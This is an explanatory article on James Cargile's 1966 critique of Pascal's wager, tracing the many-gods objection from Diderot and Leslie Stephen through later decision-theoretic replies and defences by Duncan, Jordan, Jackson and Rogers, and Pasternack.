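# James Cargile's 1966 critique of Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection

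## What is Pascal's wager, and who objected to it before Cargile?

Pascal's wager is an argument for committing oneself to God without first proving that God exists. The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) reasoned that any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss, so a person who is unsure about God does better to bet on him than against him. The most common reply, the many-gods objection, is that the same reasoning supports commitment to many incompatible gods equally well. The philosopher James Cargile gave one of the best-known versions of this reply in his 1966 article "Pascal's Wager" in the journal *Philosophy*. He restated the argument in simpler terms and showed how easily anyone can make up a rival god to whom it applies.

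### The "Infinite–nothing" fragment

Pascal set out the argument in a fragment headed "Infinite–nothing", one of his notes for an unfinished book, which were published after his death as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). The philosopher Ian Hacking described the manuscript as two pieces of paper covered on both sides with writing in all directions, crossings-out and afterthoughts, which may be why some passages are so hard to interpret. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, counts four arguments in the fragment. Philosophers who speak of "the wager" usually mean the third, but the first two lead up to it.

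Pascal begins the argument in *Pensées* by claiming that God, if he exists, has neither parts nor limits, so human beings cannot know what he is or even whether he is. "Reason can decide nothing here," he writes, and he compares the question to a coin toss at the far end of an infinite distance. An imagined opponent replies that it is then sensible not to bet at all, but Pascal answers that "you must wager." Someone who puts off the question lives without God in the meantime, which already counts as betting against him.

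Pascal first argues, without using numbers, that if you bet on God and win, you gain everything, and if you lose, you lose nothing. The opponent objects that he may be staking too much, which is reasonable, since a devout life means giving up time and pleasures that an unbeliever keeps. Pascal then compares the choice to a gamble with even chances and a stake of one life. If the prize is two lives, the game is fair. If it is three, refusing to play is foolish, so an eternity of happy life must be well worth playing for. Hacking called the assumption of even chances "a monstrous premiss", and many people do not think God's existence is that likely. Pascal's third argument does not need this assumption.

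### Expected utility and the infinite prize

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, ranks acts by their expected utility: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek illustrates this with a game that costs $1 to play. A fair coin lands; heads pays $3 and tails pays nothing. Once the player has subtracted the price, the results look like this:

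| | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 2 | −1 |
| Do not play | 0 | 0 |

A table like this, with acts as rows, possible states of the world as columns and the value of each outcome in the cells, is called a decision matrix. If money is worth its face value to the player, the expected utility of playing is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2, and that of not playing is 0, so one should play.

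Pascal had this rule himself, though in wording so compressed that it takes some algebra to recognise. A gambler's uncertain gain, he wrote, should stand to the certain stake "according to the proportion of the chances of gain and loss". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek turns the phrase into an equation. Let a game pay W with probability P, and let f be the fair price of a ticket. The player stakes f and stands to gain W − f, so

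f / (W − f) = P / (1 − P),

which simplifies to f = P × W. For the coin game the fair price is 1/2 × $3 = $1.50, and a ticket at $1 is a bargain by the same 50 cents as before.

Now let p be the probability that God exists. The standard matrix for the wager has an infinite value in one cell and finite values, whatever they may be, in the other three:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
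|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

Here f1 is the value of a devout life in a world without God, f3 is the value of an unbeliever's life in the same world, and f2 is whatever an unbeliever gets if God exists. Some commentators read Pascal as making f2 an infinite loss, while Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, takes the matrix to describe a god who lets unbelievers cease to exist. The wager favors belief even if f2 is finite, which is the more favorable assumption for the unbeliever.

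The calculation needs two rules about infinity. Adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, as Pascal himself remarks at the top of the fragment, and multiplying ∞ by a positive number also leaves ∞. The expected utility of wagering for God is then

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞ + (a finite number) = ∞,

and the expected utility of wagering against God is

p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3 = a finite number,

because a weighted average of f2 and f3 has to lie somewhere between them. Wagering for God comes out ahead, and it does so for every positive p. This is where an infinite prize differs from a merely large one. A one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 units of happiness is worth a thousandth of a unit, too little to give up much for. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinite prize has the same expected utility as the certainty of it.

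Hájek sets the argument out with three premises:

1. The matrix gives the right values.
2. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a positive probability.
3. Rationality requires you to perform the act with the greatest expected utility, when there is one.

It seems to follow that rationality requires you to wager for God. A strict atheist rejects premise 2. If p is 0, then p × ∞ is 0 by the usual convention, and the choice depends only on whether f1 or f3 is greater. Pascal claims at the end of the fragment that a believer gains even in this life by becoming honest, grateful and a sincere friend, which would make f1 greater than f3. But an atheist who knows some honest atheists has little reason to accept this claim.

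The arithmetic that makes the size of p irrelevant also causes trouble for the wager. Antony Duff in 1986 and Hájek in 2003 pointed out that a person could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is 1/2 × ∞ plus a finite number, which is still ∞. The same is true of wagering for God only if one's lottery ticket wins, or of ignoring the matter and eating a hamburger while allowing a small chance of ending up devout. Since all these acts have the same expected utility as wagering for God outright, premise 3 no longer singles out the religious life, and the argument as Pascal left it looks invalid.

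Infinite values also conflict with the continuity axiom, which decision theorists commonly assume. It holds that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as getting B for sure. Let A be salvation, B a dollar and C nothing. A gamble with any positive chance of salvation is better than the dollar, and one with no chance of salvation is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. Hájek has argued that rational preferences need not obey the axiom, and the conflict probably does not defeat the wager. Still, someone who accepts premise 3 because of the standard axioms has a reason to doubt premise 1.

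One solution is to make the prize finite but enormous, and writers before Pascal had reasoned with such prizes. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, traces wager-like arguments back to the Christian apologist Arnobius, around the year 300, and quotes the English theologian William Chillingworth, who asked in 1638 what man would not spend a penny on a little hope of gaining a hundred thousand pounds. With a finite prize, a good chance is again worth more than a poor one. But this means p matters again, so a defender has to make the prize big enough to offset the listener's doubts.

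### Taking steps towards belief

Nobody can believe something just by deciding to, and Pascal's opponent objects that he is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to copy people who were once in his position by acting as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal says these habits will weaken the passions that block faith and, in W. F. Trotter's translation, "deaden your acuteness"; the French *vous abêtira* is closer to "will make you a beast". Wagering for God therefore means taking up a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death.

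It is less clear how far the habits are supposed to produce the belief. Franklin holds that the conclusion is strictly about action. Pascal was a Jansenist, a follower of a severe Catholic movement that saw faith as an undeserved gift of God, and on Franklin's reading the holy water can at most remove obstacles to grace. That reading fits Pascal's theology better than his wording, since he writes flatly in the fragment that such practices "will naturally make you believe".

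### Objections before 1966

Voltaire thought the wager childish and a bit indecent, and the talk of winnings unsuited to so grave a subject. A defender can dismiss this objection because it doesn't change any of the payoffs. A more serious problem is that Pascal considers only two possibilities, the God of the Catholic Church or no God, and his own readers in Paris knew of another. As Franklin points out, Jesuits such as Antoine Sirmond, whom Pascal had attacked in print, held that good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation. If they were right, a person could wager against God and still receive the infinite reward.

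Denis Diderot, the philosopher and editor of the *Encyclopédie*, made the general point that an imam can say just as much as Pascal. The remark comes from an *Addition* to his *Pensées philosophiques*, first printed in 1770 in a collection that Jacques-André Naigeon edited in Holland. Later writers often date it to 1746, when the original book appeared. That book does contain the principle behind the remark. Diderot observed there that both fanatics and the true religion have martyrs, and that an argument that works for two parties proves neither right.

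Diderot was answering a simple version of the wager, in which a believer risks nothing and an unbeliever risks everything. His remark also works against the version with expected utilities, provided that the imam promises an infinite reward too. Islam and Catholicism then both have infinite expected utility, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. If the imam promised only a finite reward, Catholicism would have the higher expected utility. In either case the unbeliever's own expected utility is still finite, so for all Diderot's remark shows, he ought to join one religion or the other.

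William James, in *The Will to Believe*, explained why Pascal's readers might never have thought of the imam. James called a hypothesis live if it strikes the person who hears it as a real possibility, and dead if it does not. He gave belief in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, as an example of a hypothesis that was dead for his own audience but would be live for an Arab. Similarly, he wrote, Pascal's option is not a living one for a person who has no existing tendency to believe in masses and holy water. James is surely right about the psychology, but this doesn't settle whether a Catholic is entitled to leave the imam out of the matrix, since what feels possible depends a good deal on where one grew up.

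The English critic Leslie Stephen also made Diderot's point in *Studies of a Biographer* (1898), noting that pagans used holy water too. Stephen thought Pascal could overlook this because the known world was small in Pascal's day and history seemed to be only six thousand years long, with the Catholic Church at its centre. Faith in God and faith in the Church could then look like the same thing.

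In his more original objection, Stephen considered a piece of bread that might be poisoned. If there is even the slightest chance that it is, and I have other bread that is above suspicion, I should leave it alone. But Stephen argued that this chance gives me no reason to believe the bread is poisoned, and good reason not to treat a possibility as a certainty. Pascal could answer that he too is recommending conduct, a life of masses and holy water. But he recommends it for the sake of the belief it will produce, and Stephen wondered what God would think of that. A God who has withheld the evidence of his existence might be angry with people who make themselves believe anyway, and might damn them for "deliberate self-deception". Pascal's God wants people to believe in him even if he has given them no reason to. Stephen asked how likely it is that God acts on that principle rather than the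 opposite one.

Duncan, following the philosopher Jeff Jordan, credits Stephen with the first use against the wager of a sceptic-favouring god, meaning a possible god who rewards non-believers but not believers. This slightly overstates Stephen's argument, in which God punishes the self-deceived but is not said to reward honest doubters. David Hume had come closer to the idea of such a reward in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, though without mentioning Pascal: if God were inclined to take offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics, who try to suspend judgment on such lofty subjects, would have a claim on his indulgence.

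Stephen's God undermines the calculation even without the reward. If eternal damnation counts as an infinite loss, the row for wagering for God contains a chance of ∞ and a chance of −∞, and ∞ − ∞ has no defined value. Any nonzero chance that such a God exists therefore leaves the wager with no basis for recommending a choice. This doesn't show that unbelief is as good a bet as faith, because a doubter would still need some chance of an infinite reward.

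## What did Cargile argue in 1966?

Cargile, who worked at the University of Virginia, made his argument in an eight-page article. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists a 1982 reprint in Steven Cahn and David Shatz's anthology *Contemporary Philosophy of Religion*. Cargile opens by complaining that Pascal's use of the theories of probability and games is "unclear and unnecessarily complicated". He offers a "creative" reformulation designed to avoid some of the actual and potential objections to the original. More than half of the works in his bibliography are French studies of Pascal. It lists neither Diderot nor Stephen, so he may have arrived at the many-gods objection independently, though he could easily have come across their remarks elsewhere.

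### The wager without the odds

Pascal's argument can be stated without much of its technical detail. The philosopher Paul Faulkner (2019) outlines the wager without the odds in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, a paper that draws on Cargile's article. On his version, a believer gains eternal happiness if God exists, so it is in your interest to believe, and therefore to take up the practices that can lead to belief.

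Stated like this, the argument needs no decision matrix and no rules for multiplying infinity. It still depends on probability, even if it uses no number, because pursuing a prize is in your interest only if there is a real chance of getting it. For example, nobody knows whether some stranger plans to leave his house to the first person who writes to him in Welsh. A free house would be very welcome, but few people would take Welsh lessons for that reason.

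William James complained that a faith adopted out of self-interest, after a "mechanical calculation," would lack the soul of real faith, and he thought that God might enjoy refusing these believers their reward. Cargile remarks that a person who does come to believe "may genuinely despise his old sceptical self" and shudder at having once acted from self-interest. Faulkner uses this remark to answer James. He argues that someone who starts going to Mass for selfish reasons doesn't yet have faith, so calling his faith poor is no criticism. Faith comes later, if at all, and Faulkner compares the process to going to sleep, where a person can lie down in a dark room but then has to let sleep happen.

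This is a good answer to James but a weaker one to Stephen, whose God objected to people making themselves believe without evidence. A convert can be ashamed of his old selfishness and still have no evidence. His change of heart also gives no reason to prefer one religion to another. If rites can produce sincere belief in Catholics, they can presumably produce it in followers of other gods, who would look back on their sceptical years with the same contempt.

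### A god for every number

Cargile's best-known example, as Hájek reports it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves a different god for each real number, or point on the number line. The god for a number x prefers contemplating x to any other activity, so there is one god for 7, another for 7.01 and another for π. This preference alone gives nobody a reason to worship the god, so the example must also suppose that the god gives infinite happiness to people who share its preference and to nobody else. Kevin Grumball's doctoral thesis *Pascal's Wager* (2013), which defends the wager, includes this condition by describing a god who accepts only those who can name his favourite real number.

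Cargile's recipe lets anyone produce more gods than a defender of the wager could ever deal with, and nobody need ever have believed in any of them. Diderot's imam, by contrast, belonged to an old religion with many believers. J. L. Mackie still argued in Diderot's way in 1982, when he pointed out that the one true church might be that of the Mormons, the Sunnis or the worshippers of Odin. A defender might hope to deal with rivals like these one at a time, since there are only so many of them.

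A single invented god is enough to cause trouble, and it is easier to work with. As an illustration, suppose that a listener gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the God of an established church and 1 in a trillion to the god of a sect that somebody made up this morning. The church's God gives infinite happiness to people who attend its services, and the sect's god gives it to people who stay away from them. The expected utilities are then

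church: 1/1,000 × ∞ + (a finite number) = ∞

sect: 1/1,000,000,000,000 × ∞ + (a finite number) = ∞.

If the prize were a quadrillion units of happiness instead, the chance of it would be worth a trillion units to the churchgoer and only a thousand to the sect's follower. The choice would probably be easy. With an infinite prize, the church loses this billionfold advantage. The listener can't meet both sets of demands. Some defenders would break the tie by choosing the likelier god, but Pascal's own argument contains no such rule.

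Hájek mentions two ways critics can use a parody like this. One is to show that the wager proves too much. Suppose the listener works through the argument for the church using a matrix with only two columns, one where its God exists and one where he doesn't, and then does the same for the sect. Each time he finds that he is rationally required to commit himself. He would then have to both attend services and stay away from them, so there must be a mistake in the reasoning. To make this point, the critic doesn't have to take the sect seriously, but only to ask what entitles the defender to accept the argument in one case and reject it in the other.

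Alternatively, the critic can add the sect's god to the matrix as a genuine rival by splitting the column "God does not exist" into "the sect's god exists" and "neither god exists". This is a claim about the decision the listener actually faces, and it requires him to give the sect's god a positive probability. "Nobody believes that" is a fair reply here, and if the listener's probability is zero, the new column makes no difference.

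The same reply is weaker against the charge that the wager proves too much, because the defender has to explain why the church's God deserves a positive probability. If the reason is just that this God might exist, the sect's God deserves one too. If the reason is evidence, the wager depends on evidence about God. A little evidence would be enough, but Pascal began the argument by saying that reason can't decide whether God exists.

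### From possible to probable

According to Faulkner, Cargile makes a closely related complaint on the last page of his article. The wager assumes that God's existence has a probability above zero because it is logically possible, and Cargile objects that this doesn't follow. Faulkner calls the assumption a "principle of indifference", though philosophers normally use that name for the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when there is nothing to choose between them. Hájek shows how that rule can go wrong with the example of a lottery player, who will either win or not win but does not have a 1/2 chance of winning. The assumption Cargile rejects is weaker and is usually called regularity. Duncan describes this view, that only contradictions should have zero probability, as common.

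Rejecting regularity leaves the probability of God's existence open, so it doesn't commit anyone to atheism. But a defender of the wager then needs some reason to put that probability above zero.

Defenders of the wager can reject regularity too. As Grumball reports, Jeff Jordan does this to rule out a god who rewards people for stepping on every third crack in the pavement. Jordan's example is the statement "I did not have parents", which contains no contradiction, though everyone knows it is false of themselves. He concludes that a hypothesis can be conceivable and still have zero probability, so the pavement god can too. But someone who is extremely sure that he had parents can still allow one chance in a trillion trillion that he didn't, and a chance that small is enough for the critic's argument when the prize is infinite.

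The philosopher Paul Saka replied to Jordan that one needs a reason to give a hypothesis zero probability, whereas Grumball thinks one needs a reason to give it any other probability. The disagreement matters a great deal for invented gods, because people have few arguments for or against most of them.

### How many gods can have a positive probability?

Cargile's real numbers make a better case against regularity than Jordan's missing parents. If at most one of the number gods exists, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So for any positive whole number n, at most n of the gods can have a probability of 1/n or more, because the probabilities of n + 1 such gods would add up to more than 1. For example, at most a thousand gods can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more.

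All the gods with a positive real probability could be put on a list, starting with those whose probability is at least 1/2, then adding any others with at least 1/3, then any others with at least 1/4, and so on. Each stage adds only finitely many gods. The list might never end, but every god with a positive real probability would be on it, because every positive real number is at least 1/n for some whole number n. Mathematicians call a collection countable if it fits on a list like this, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers are not countable. So all but countably many of Cargile's gods must have a probability that is either zero or infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

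If there is one god for every real number, the gods can't all have positive probability. This doesn't follow merely from there being infinitely many gods. Graham Oppy, whom Grumball quotes, proposed a god for each natural number n who rewards all and only the people who live for exactly n years. These gods could have probabilities of, for example, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2 and leave the other 1/2 for everything else. They couldn't all have the same positive probability, but nobody has to consider them equally likely.

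Some coherent hypotheses therefore have zero probability, at least for anyone who uses ordinary probabilities. Cargile's complaint on his last page requires this result. It is less useful to a critic who wants to fill the decision matrix with rival gods, because 0 × ∞ counts as 0, so nearly all the number gods drop out of the calculation again.

Infinitesimal probabilities are harder to deal with. Pascal himself ruled them out when he spoke of one chance of gain against "a finite number of chances of loss". Richard Gale, who invented the pavement god, suggested that an infinite reward multiplied by an infinitesimal chance is itself infinitesimal. Grumball is right to reply that this depends on the two quantities. Let N be an infinite number and 1/N an infinitesimal one, in a system that allows both:

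- A reward of N with a chance of 1/N is worth 1.
- A reward of N² with a chance of 1/N is worth N, which is infinite.
- A reward of N with a chance of 1/N² is worth 1/N, which is infinitesimal.

The symbol ∞ covers both N and N², so it can't settle the matter. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) develop a decision theory that can handle such differences and apply it to the wager. They use the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers of many sizes. With these numbers, the value of following a number god depends on exactly how large its reward is and how small its chance is, and it is hard to see how anyone could know either.

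### Grumball's two questions

Grumball attributes to Oppy and others the argument that, with so many possible gods, the chance of picking the right one must be infinitesimal. He replies that 2 + 2 has infinitely many wrong answers, yet nobody thinks this makes the right one hard to find. Similarly, imagining infinitely many Kevin Grumballs living in Britain would not make the real one take longer to find.

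Cargile admits that nobody could finish considering uncountably many gods one by one, so he first asks whether any god uses a number to decide who is saved and then, if so, which number. Someone who answers no to the first question doesn't need to answer the second.

Even someone unsure of the first answer can see why adding more number gods doesn't raise their combined probability. If the chance that at least one number god exists is one in a million, that is the total to be divided among them. The probability of the church's God is the same whether that total is divided among the gods of ten numbers or of all numbers.

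But answering the first question with a confident no does not settle it. Because the prize is infinite, the probability has to be exactly zero. If one chance in a million remains, it matters how people divide it. If they spread it evenly over all the numbers between 0 and 1, each number gets zero, and contemplating any one of them gains nothing. But people are unlikely to divide it so evenly. Someone who thinks a god would sooner favour 7 than some nameless decimal might give the god of 7 one chance in a billion, and contemplating 7 would then have infinite expected utility, just as going to church does.

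Grumball also argues that people should ignore these gods even if the first question stays open. Since people can't know which number the god requires, they can't reduce the risk of getting it wrong, so they should accept that risk and attend to others that they can reduce. This seems too quick, because a person who contemplates 7 has reduced the risk a little. What the god of 7 wants is clear, and the only doubt is whether it exists, which is also Pascal's doubt about the God of the Catholic Church. Grumball's argument also doesn't apply to the sect that somebody made up this morning, since it has only one god and joining it doesn't require guessing a number.

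## Can a defender of the wager set the invented gods aside?

A defender of the wager can include a rival god in the decision matrix and argue that the church's God is still the better bet, or he can look for a reason to leave the rival out. Either way, he first needs to know how much including it would weaken the argument for the wager.

### Matrices with several gods

Duncan begins with Diderot's imam and imagines one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims, each letting everybody else cease to exist. As before, the wager gives an unbeliever no grounds for choosing between the two religions, but it still supports joining one of them. Saka reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* that Jordan and Bradley Armour-Garb accept this result and hold that the wager at least leads to theism of some kind.

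An unbeliever might reply that God could be generous and save everyone. This would make his own expected utility infinite too, but it doesn't help him much. Believers would also benefit from a generous god, and they have an extra chance with the god of their own religion. He does better with a sceptic-favouring god, who saves non-believers and lets believers cease to exist. Duncan's matrix then looks like this:

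| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose non-belief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Each row now contains an infinite reward, so all three choices have infinite expected utility. The unbeliever only has to allow some chance that the sceptic-favouring god exists. He doesn't have to believe in it, which would make him a theist of a sort. Mackie, Oppy, Michael Martin and Simon Blackburn have all used a god like this. Martin's version, which Hájek mentions in his notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

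The infinite reward doesn't have to come from a god. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (2019), Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers discuss a suggestion by Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober that some undiscovered law of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Saka's example is a kind of atheistic Buddhism in which people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds, which they can't do while occupied with God. Saka's example is harder for Jordan and Armour-Garb to set aside, because it resembles a religion that people actually practise.

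### Breaking ties by probability

Duncan uses the term "ambitious" many-gods objection for the claim that any chance of a sceptic-favouring god, however small, defeats the wager. He thinks this objection fails, and he uses two lottery tickets, Safe Bet and Long Shot, to explain why. In each lottery, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 999,999 black balls and one white one. Safe Bet wins if the ball is black, and Long Shot wins if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone should take Safe Bet. But if the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility.

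It would be absurd to conclude that it makes no difference which ticket you take. The philosopher Amanda Askell makes the same point in *Common objections to Pascal's wager* with two doors at the gates of heaven. One leads straight in, and the other gives a one-in-a-billion chance of getting in but otherwise leads to annihilation. She argues that anyone with even a slight preference for the first door has given up the many-gods objection.

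George Schlesinger turned this intuition into a tie-breaking rule. Where expected utilities are infinite, he wrote, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". The rule is best understood as comparing acts. Someone deciding whether to go to church should add up the probabilities of all the gods who would reward him for going, then do the same for staying at home. Gods who save everyone add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the comparison. Under this rule, a church with one chance in a thousand of being right is a better bet than a newly invented sect with one chance in a trillion.

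Other ways of describing the prize make probabilities matter without Schlesinger's rule, which a critic might say he added just to rescue the wager. Duncan replaces ∞ with H, a finite number as large as anyone likes. Safe Bet is then worth 0.999999 × H and Long Shot 0.000001 × H, so the first is 999,999 times as good. Hájek objected that God could always have made a better heaven than one worth H, and that sects could keep promising greater rewards than one another. Duncan answers that H only models the idea that salvation is incomparably good and doesn't measure how good it is.

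*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps the prize infinite but measures it with the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that can be multiplied and compared like ordinary ones. If ω is one of these infinite numbers and an eternity in heaven is worth kω, then a probability p of getting there is worth pkω. Half the chance is worth half as much, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is worse than simply doing it.

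Jackson and Rogers compare infinite rewards by adding them up over longer and longer periods. A heaven with 100 units of happiness a day and a heaven with one unit a day both add up to infinity, but after any number of days the first has given 100 times as much. They therefore call the many-gods objection a "structural, but not substantive" problem. Their worked example is a man called Peter, who has to choose between eight simplified worldviews. He gives these probabilities:

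- 50% to atheism
- 20% to the view that everyone goes to heaven
- 10% each to an afterlife of 10,000 years, loosely based on Plato, and a Buddhist one of 100 trillion years
- 3% each to Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam
- 1% to Christianity.

Each heaven in the example gives 10 units of happiness a year. The Muslim and Christian hells take away 20 units a year, and the other hells take away 10. Over a single year, atheism has the highest expected utility. Over longer periods the finite afterlives matter less, until Islam leads with 1.5 units a year, followed by Mormonism and Hinduism with 1.2, Christianity with 0.9 and the rest with 0.6. Jackson and Rogers accept that Christianity may not have the highest expected utility under their method, and that someone who thinks Mougin and Sober's law of nature is likely enough should remain an atheist.

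Peter considers Islam no likelier than Mormonism or Hinduism, so it wins only because its hell is worse. This suggests an opening for people who invent gods. Suppose that the church's God offers 10 units of happiness a day, and the god of this morning's sect offers 20 billion. Their expected utilities per day are

church: 1/1,000 × 10 = 0.01

sect: 1/1,000,000,000,000 × 20,000,000,000 = 0.02.

The sect now wins, despite being a billion times less likely. Jackson and Rogers notice the danger of such a "super-worldview" in a footnote. They assume that nobody can feel infinite happiness in a single moment, but the sect's god only needs to offer a very large finite amount, so they would have to limit the finite amount too. Schlesinger's rule and Duncan's H avoid the problem by treating all heavens as equally good, which is easier to accept if there is a limit to how happy a human being can be.

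Breaking ties also doesn't answer a critic who uses the sect only to show that the wager proves too much. The critic's two-column matrix contains only the sect's god, so there is no tie to break. If the defender objects that this matrix leaves out the church's God, the critic can reply that Pascal's matrix leaves out the sect's god. A defender who insists on including every rival therefore has to give up Pascal's matrix too and argue about which god is likelier, although the wager was supposed to work for any positive probability.

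### Is a god who rewards believers likelier than one who rewards sceptics?

Suppose the defender takes up this argument. Let pc be the probability of the Christian-favouring god and ps that of the sceptic-favouring god, and put H in place of each ∞ in Duncan's matrix. The expected utility of Christianity minus that of non-belief is then

H × (pc − ps) + (a finite number),

where the finite number comes from the ordinary gains and losses of each way of life. Because H is so large, this number hardly matters unless pc and ps are practically equal. So Christianity is the better choice, for all practical purposes, if and only if pc is greater than ps. A probability of 0.00002 against 0.00001 would be enough.

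Duncan argues, in what he calls the "modest" many-gods objection, that a defender can't show that pc is greater. The New Testament is some evidence for the Christian-favouring god, and no scripture supports the other. But he considers this evidence very weak, partly because the Gospels are inconsistent in places and were written decades after the events by people who had not witnessed them.

He sets a moral argument against this evidence. A perfect god would not deny people salvation because of morally innocent beliefs, so the probability of each god is well below 1%. Philip Quinn had argued that no one deserves an infinite reward, so God wrongs nobody by withholding it. Duncan compares such a God to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child in her class except one with red hair. None of the children has earned candy, but she has still treated that child unfairly.

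The sceptic-favouring god is also unfair, though Duncan thinks less so. The wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence of God, and those who withhold belief in that position are reasoning well, so a god who rewards them is at least rewarding a virtue. The Christian-favouring god leaves people without enough evidence and then rewards them for believing anyway. Duncan concludes that the sceptic-favouring god's moral advantage may cancel out the Christian-favouring god's advantage from scripture, and that nobody can weigh the two precisely enough to tell which god is more likely.

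Askell disagrees. She accepts that God's hiddenness might point to a god who dislikes belief, but suspects that the historical testimony for gods who reward it is stronger evidence. Jackson and Rogers even think God would prefer a follower of the wrong religion to an unbeliever. They imagine a parent who invites two children to a wedding anniversary. One brings a present the parent didn't want, and the other ignores the invitation and says the parent doesn't exist. Most parents would be happier with the first child. But the second child seems worse because he received an invitation, and the people Pascal is addressing don't know whether anybody invited them.

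Part of Duncan's argument is also weak. He says that since both probabilities are tiny, the difference between them must be tiny too, and would take extraordinary precision to detect. But people can often compare tiny probabilities. Lightning is unlikely to strike a particular house this year, and even less likely to strike it twice. If the god who favours Christians were a thousand times more likely than the one who favours sceptics, it wouldn't matter how small both probabilities were. The modest objection therefore depends on whether the moral argument offsets the testimony, and reasonable people will probably disagree about that.

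Duncan explains more convincingly why the wager faces this difficulty. Christians who believed that God saves only Christians usually believed that he had given people sufficient evidence of the truth, which made the policy look fair. The wager keeps the policy but assumes that the evidence is insufficient. So the more seriously someone takes Pascal's claim that reason can't decide whether God exists, the less he should expect a good God to refuse to save unbelievers.

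### Gods without a tradition

Jordan would rather keep the invented gods out of the matrix. According to Lawrence Pasternack's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2012), Jordan calls a god with no living tradition behind it "maximally implausible", because generations of inquirers have not had the chance to examine it. A tossed coin could land on its edge, but a sensible gambler considers only heads and tails. Jackson and Rogers similarly point out that there are always infinitely many ways the world could be, so nobody could make a decision if the matrix had to include them all.

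But a gambler can ignore the edge of the coin only because so little depends on it. If someone offered him infinite happiness for winning a bet on the edge, he would have to take it seriously. Saka makes the same general complaint in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he asks what could justify ignoring, when the stakes are this high, an option that everyone admits is possible.

Pasternack also doubts that tradition deserves so much trust. Jordan calls earlier generations our "epistemic peers", but Pasternack argues that equally intelligent people can know different things. Newton may have been no cleverer than Thomas Aquinas, but he knew about inertia, which undermines Aquinas's argument that moving things need a first mover. People also believed for centuries that demons caused disease. Besides, every religion was new once, and the first Christians had no Christian tradition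 to rely on. By Jordan's standard, they should have dismissed Christianity as maximally implausible. Saka had already raised this problem in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (2001).

Franklin defends a narrower claim, that the worldly Parisians of 1660 whom Pascal was addressing had only two serious options, Catholicism and atheism. According to Hájek in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka replied in 2018 that those Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions of Greece, Rome and the New World. They could also easily have imagined others.

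Tradition makes more sense as a reason to give invented gods a lower probability. Over the centuries, many people have reported experiences of the church's God, while nobody has reported any of the sect's. Under the tie-breaking rule, a lower probability is enough for the defender, at least against gods that someone has just made up. Tradition doesn't help him against Islam or Buddhism. It also doesn't answer the critic who says that the wager proves too much, because a new god could still have a probability above zero.

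### The simplest god

William Lycan and Schlesinger tried to explain, without relying on tradition, why Pascal's God should be more likely than his rivals. When several scientific theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an "absolutely perfect" God is the simplest hypothesis of its kind, because God's other traditional qualities all follow from his perfection. The hypothesis of a god who loves the number 7 is less simple, because it leaves unexplained why he loves 7 rather than another number.

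Saka (2001) rejects this argument on much the same grounds as the appeal to tradition. The argument does seem to give some reason to prefer a perfect God to the god of 7. But the wager needs a God who rewards believers, and perfection doesn't obviously imply that. A perfect God might instead reward honest doubters, or everyone who has lived a good life. If Duncan is right about fairness, either policy would be easier to reconcile with perfection than saving only believers. So simplicity may count against gods with arbitrary tastes, but it doesn't count much against one who favours sceptics.

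### Gods that don't fit the decision problem

Pasternack wants a defence that atheists could also accept, so he looks for limits within the decision problem itself. One is that if a god exists, everyone who chooses it must get the same result. The Norse trickster Loki might save one worshipper and reject another on a whim. Pasternack argues that nobody can fill in the cells of the decision matrix for such a god, so it must be left out.

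This seems too strict. Decision theory handles lotteries even though people who buy the same kind of ticket get different results. Loki's column could likewise be split in two, one where he saves the worshipper and one where he doesn't. The worshipper would have to estimate how likely each is, but he already has to do that for the existence of every god. In any case, most invented gods, including the god of 7, the sect's god and the god who favours sceptics, would always keep their promises.

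Pasternack agrees that this requirement isn't enough by itself, and he adds others. His main test case is a god who saves only people who always wear purple slippers indoors. If purple slippers really are the most important thing in life, then anyone who chooses this god must admit that he has been badly wrong about what is valuable, so he can hardly trust his own calculation of expected utility. If the slippers are as trivial as they look, the god is unjust. Immanuel Kant held that practical reason must assume that people will ultimately be happy in proportion to their moral worth, and Pasternack argues that choosing an unjust god would contradict this assumption.

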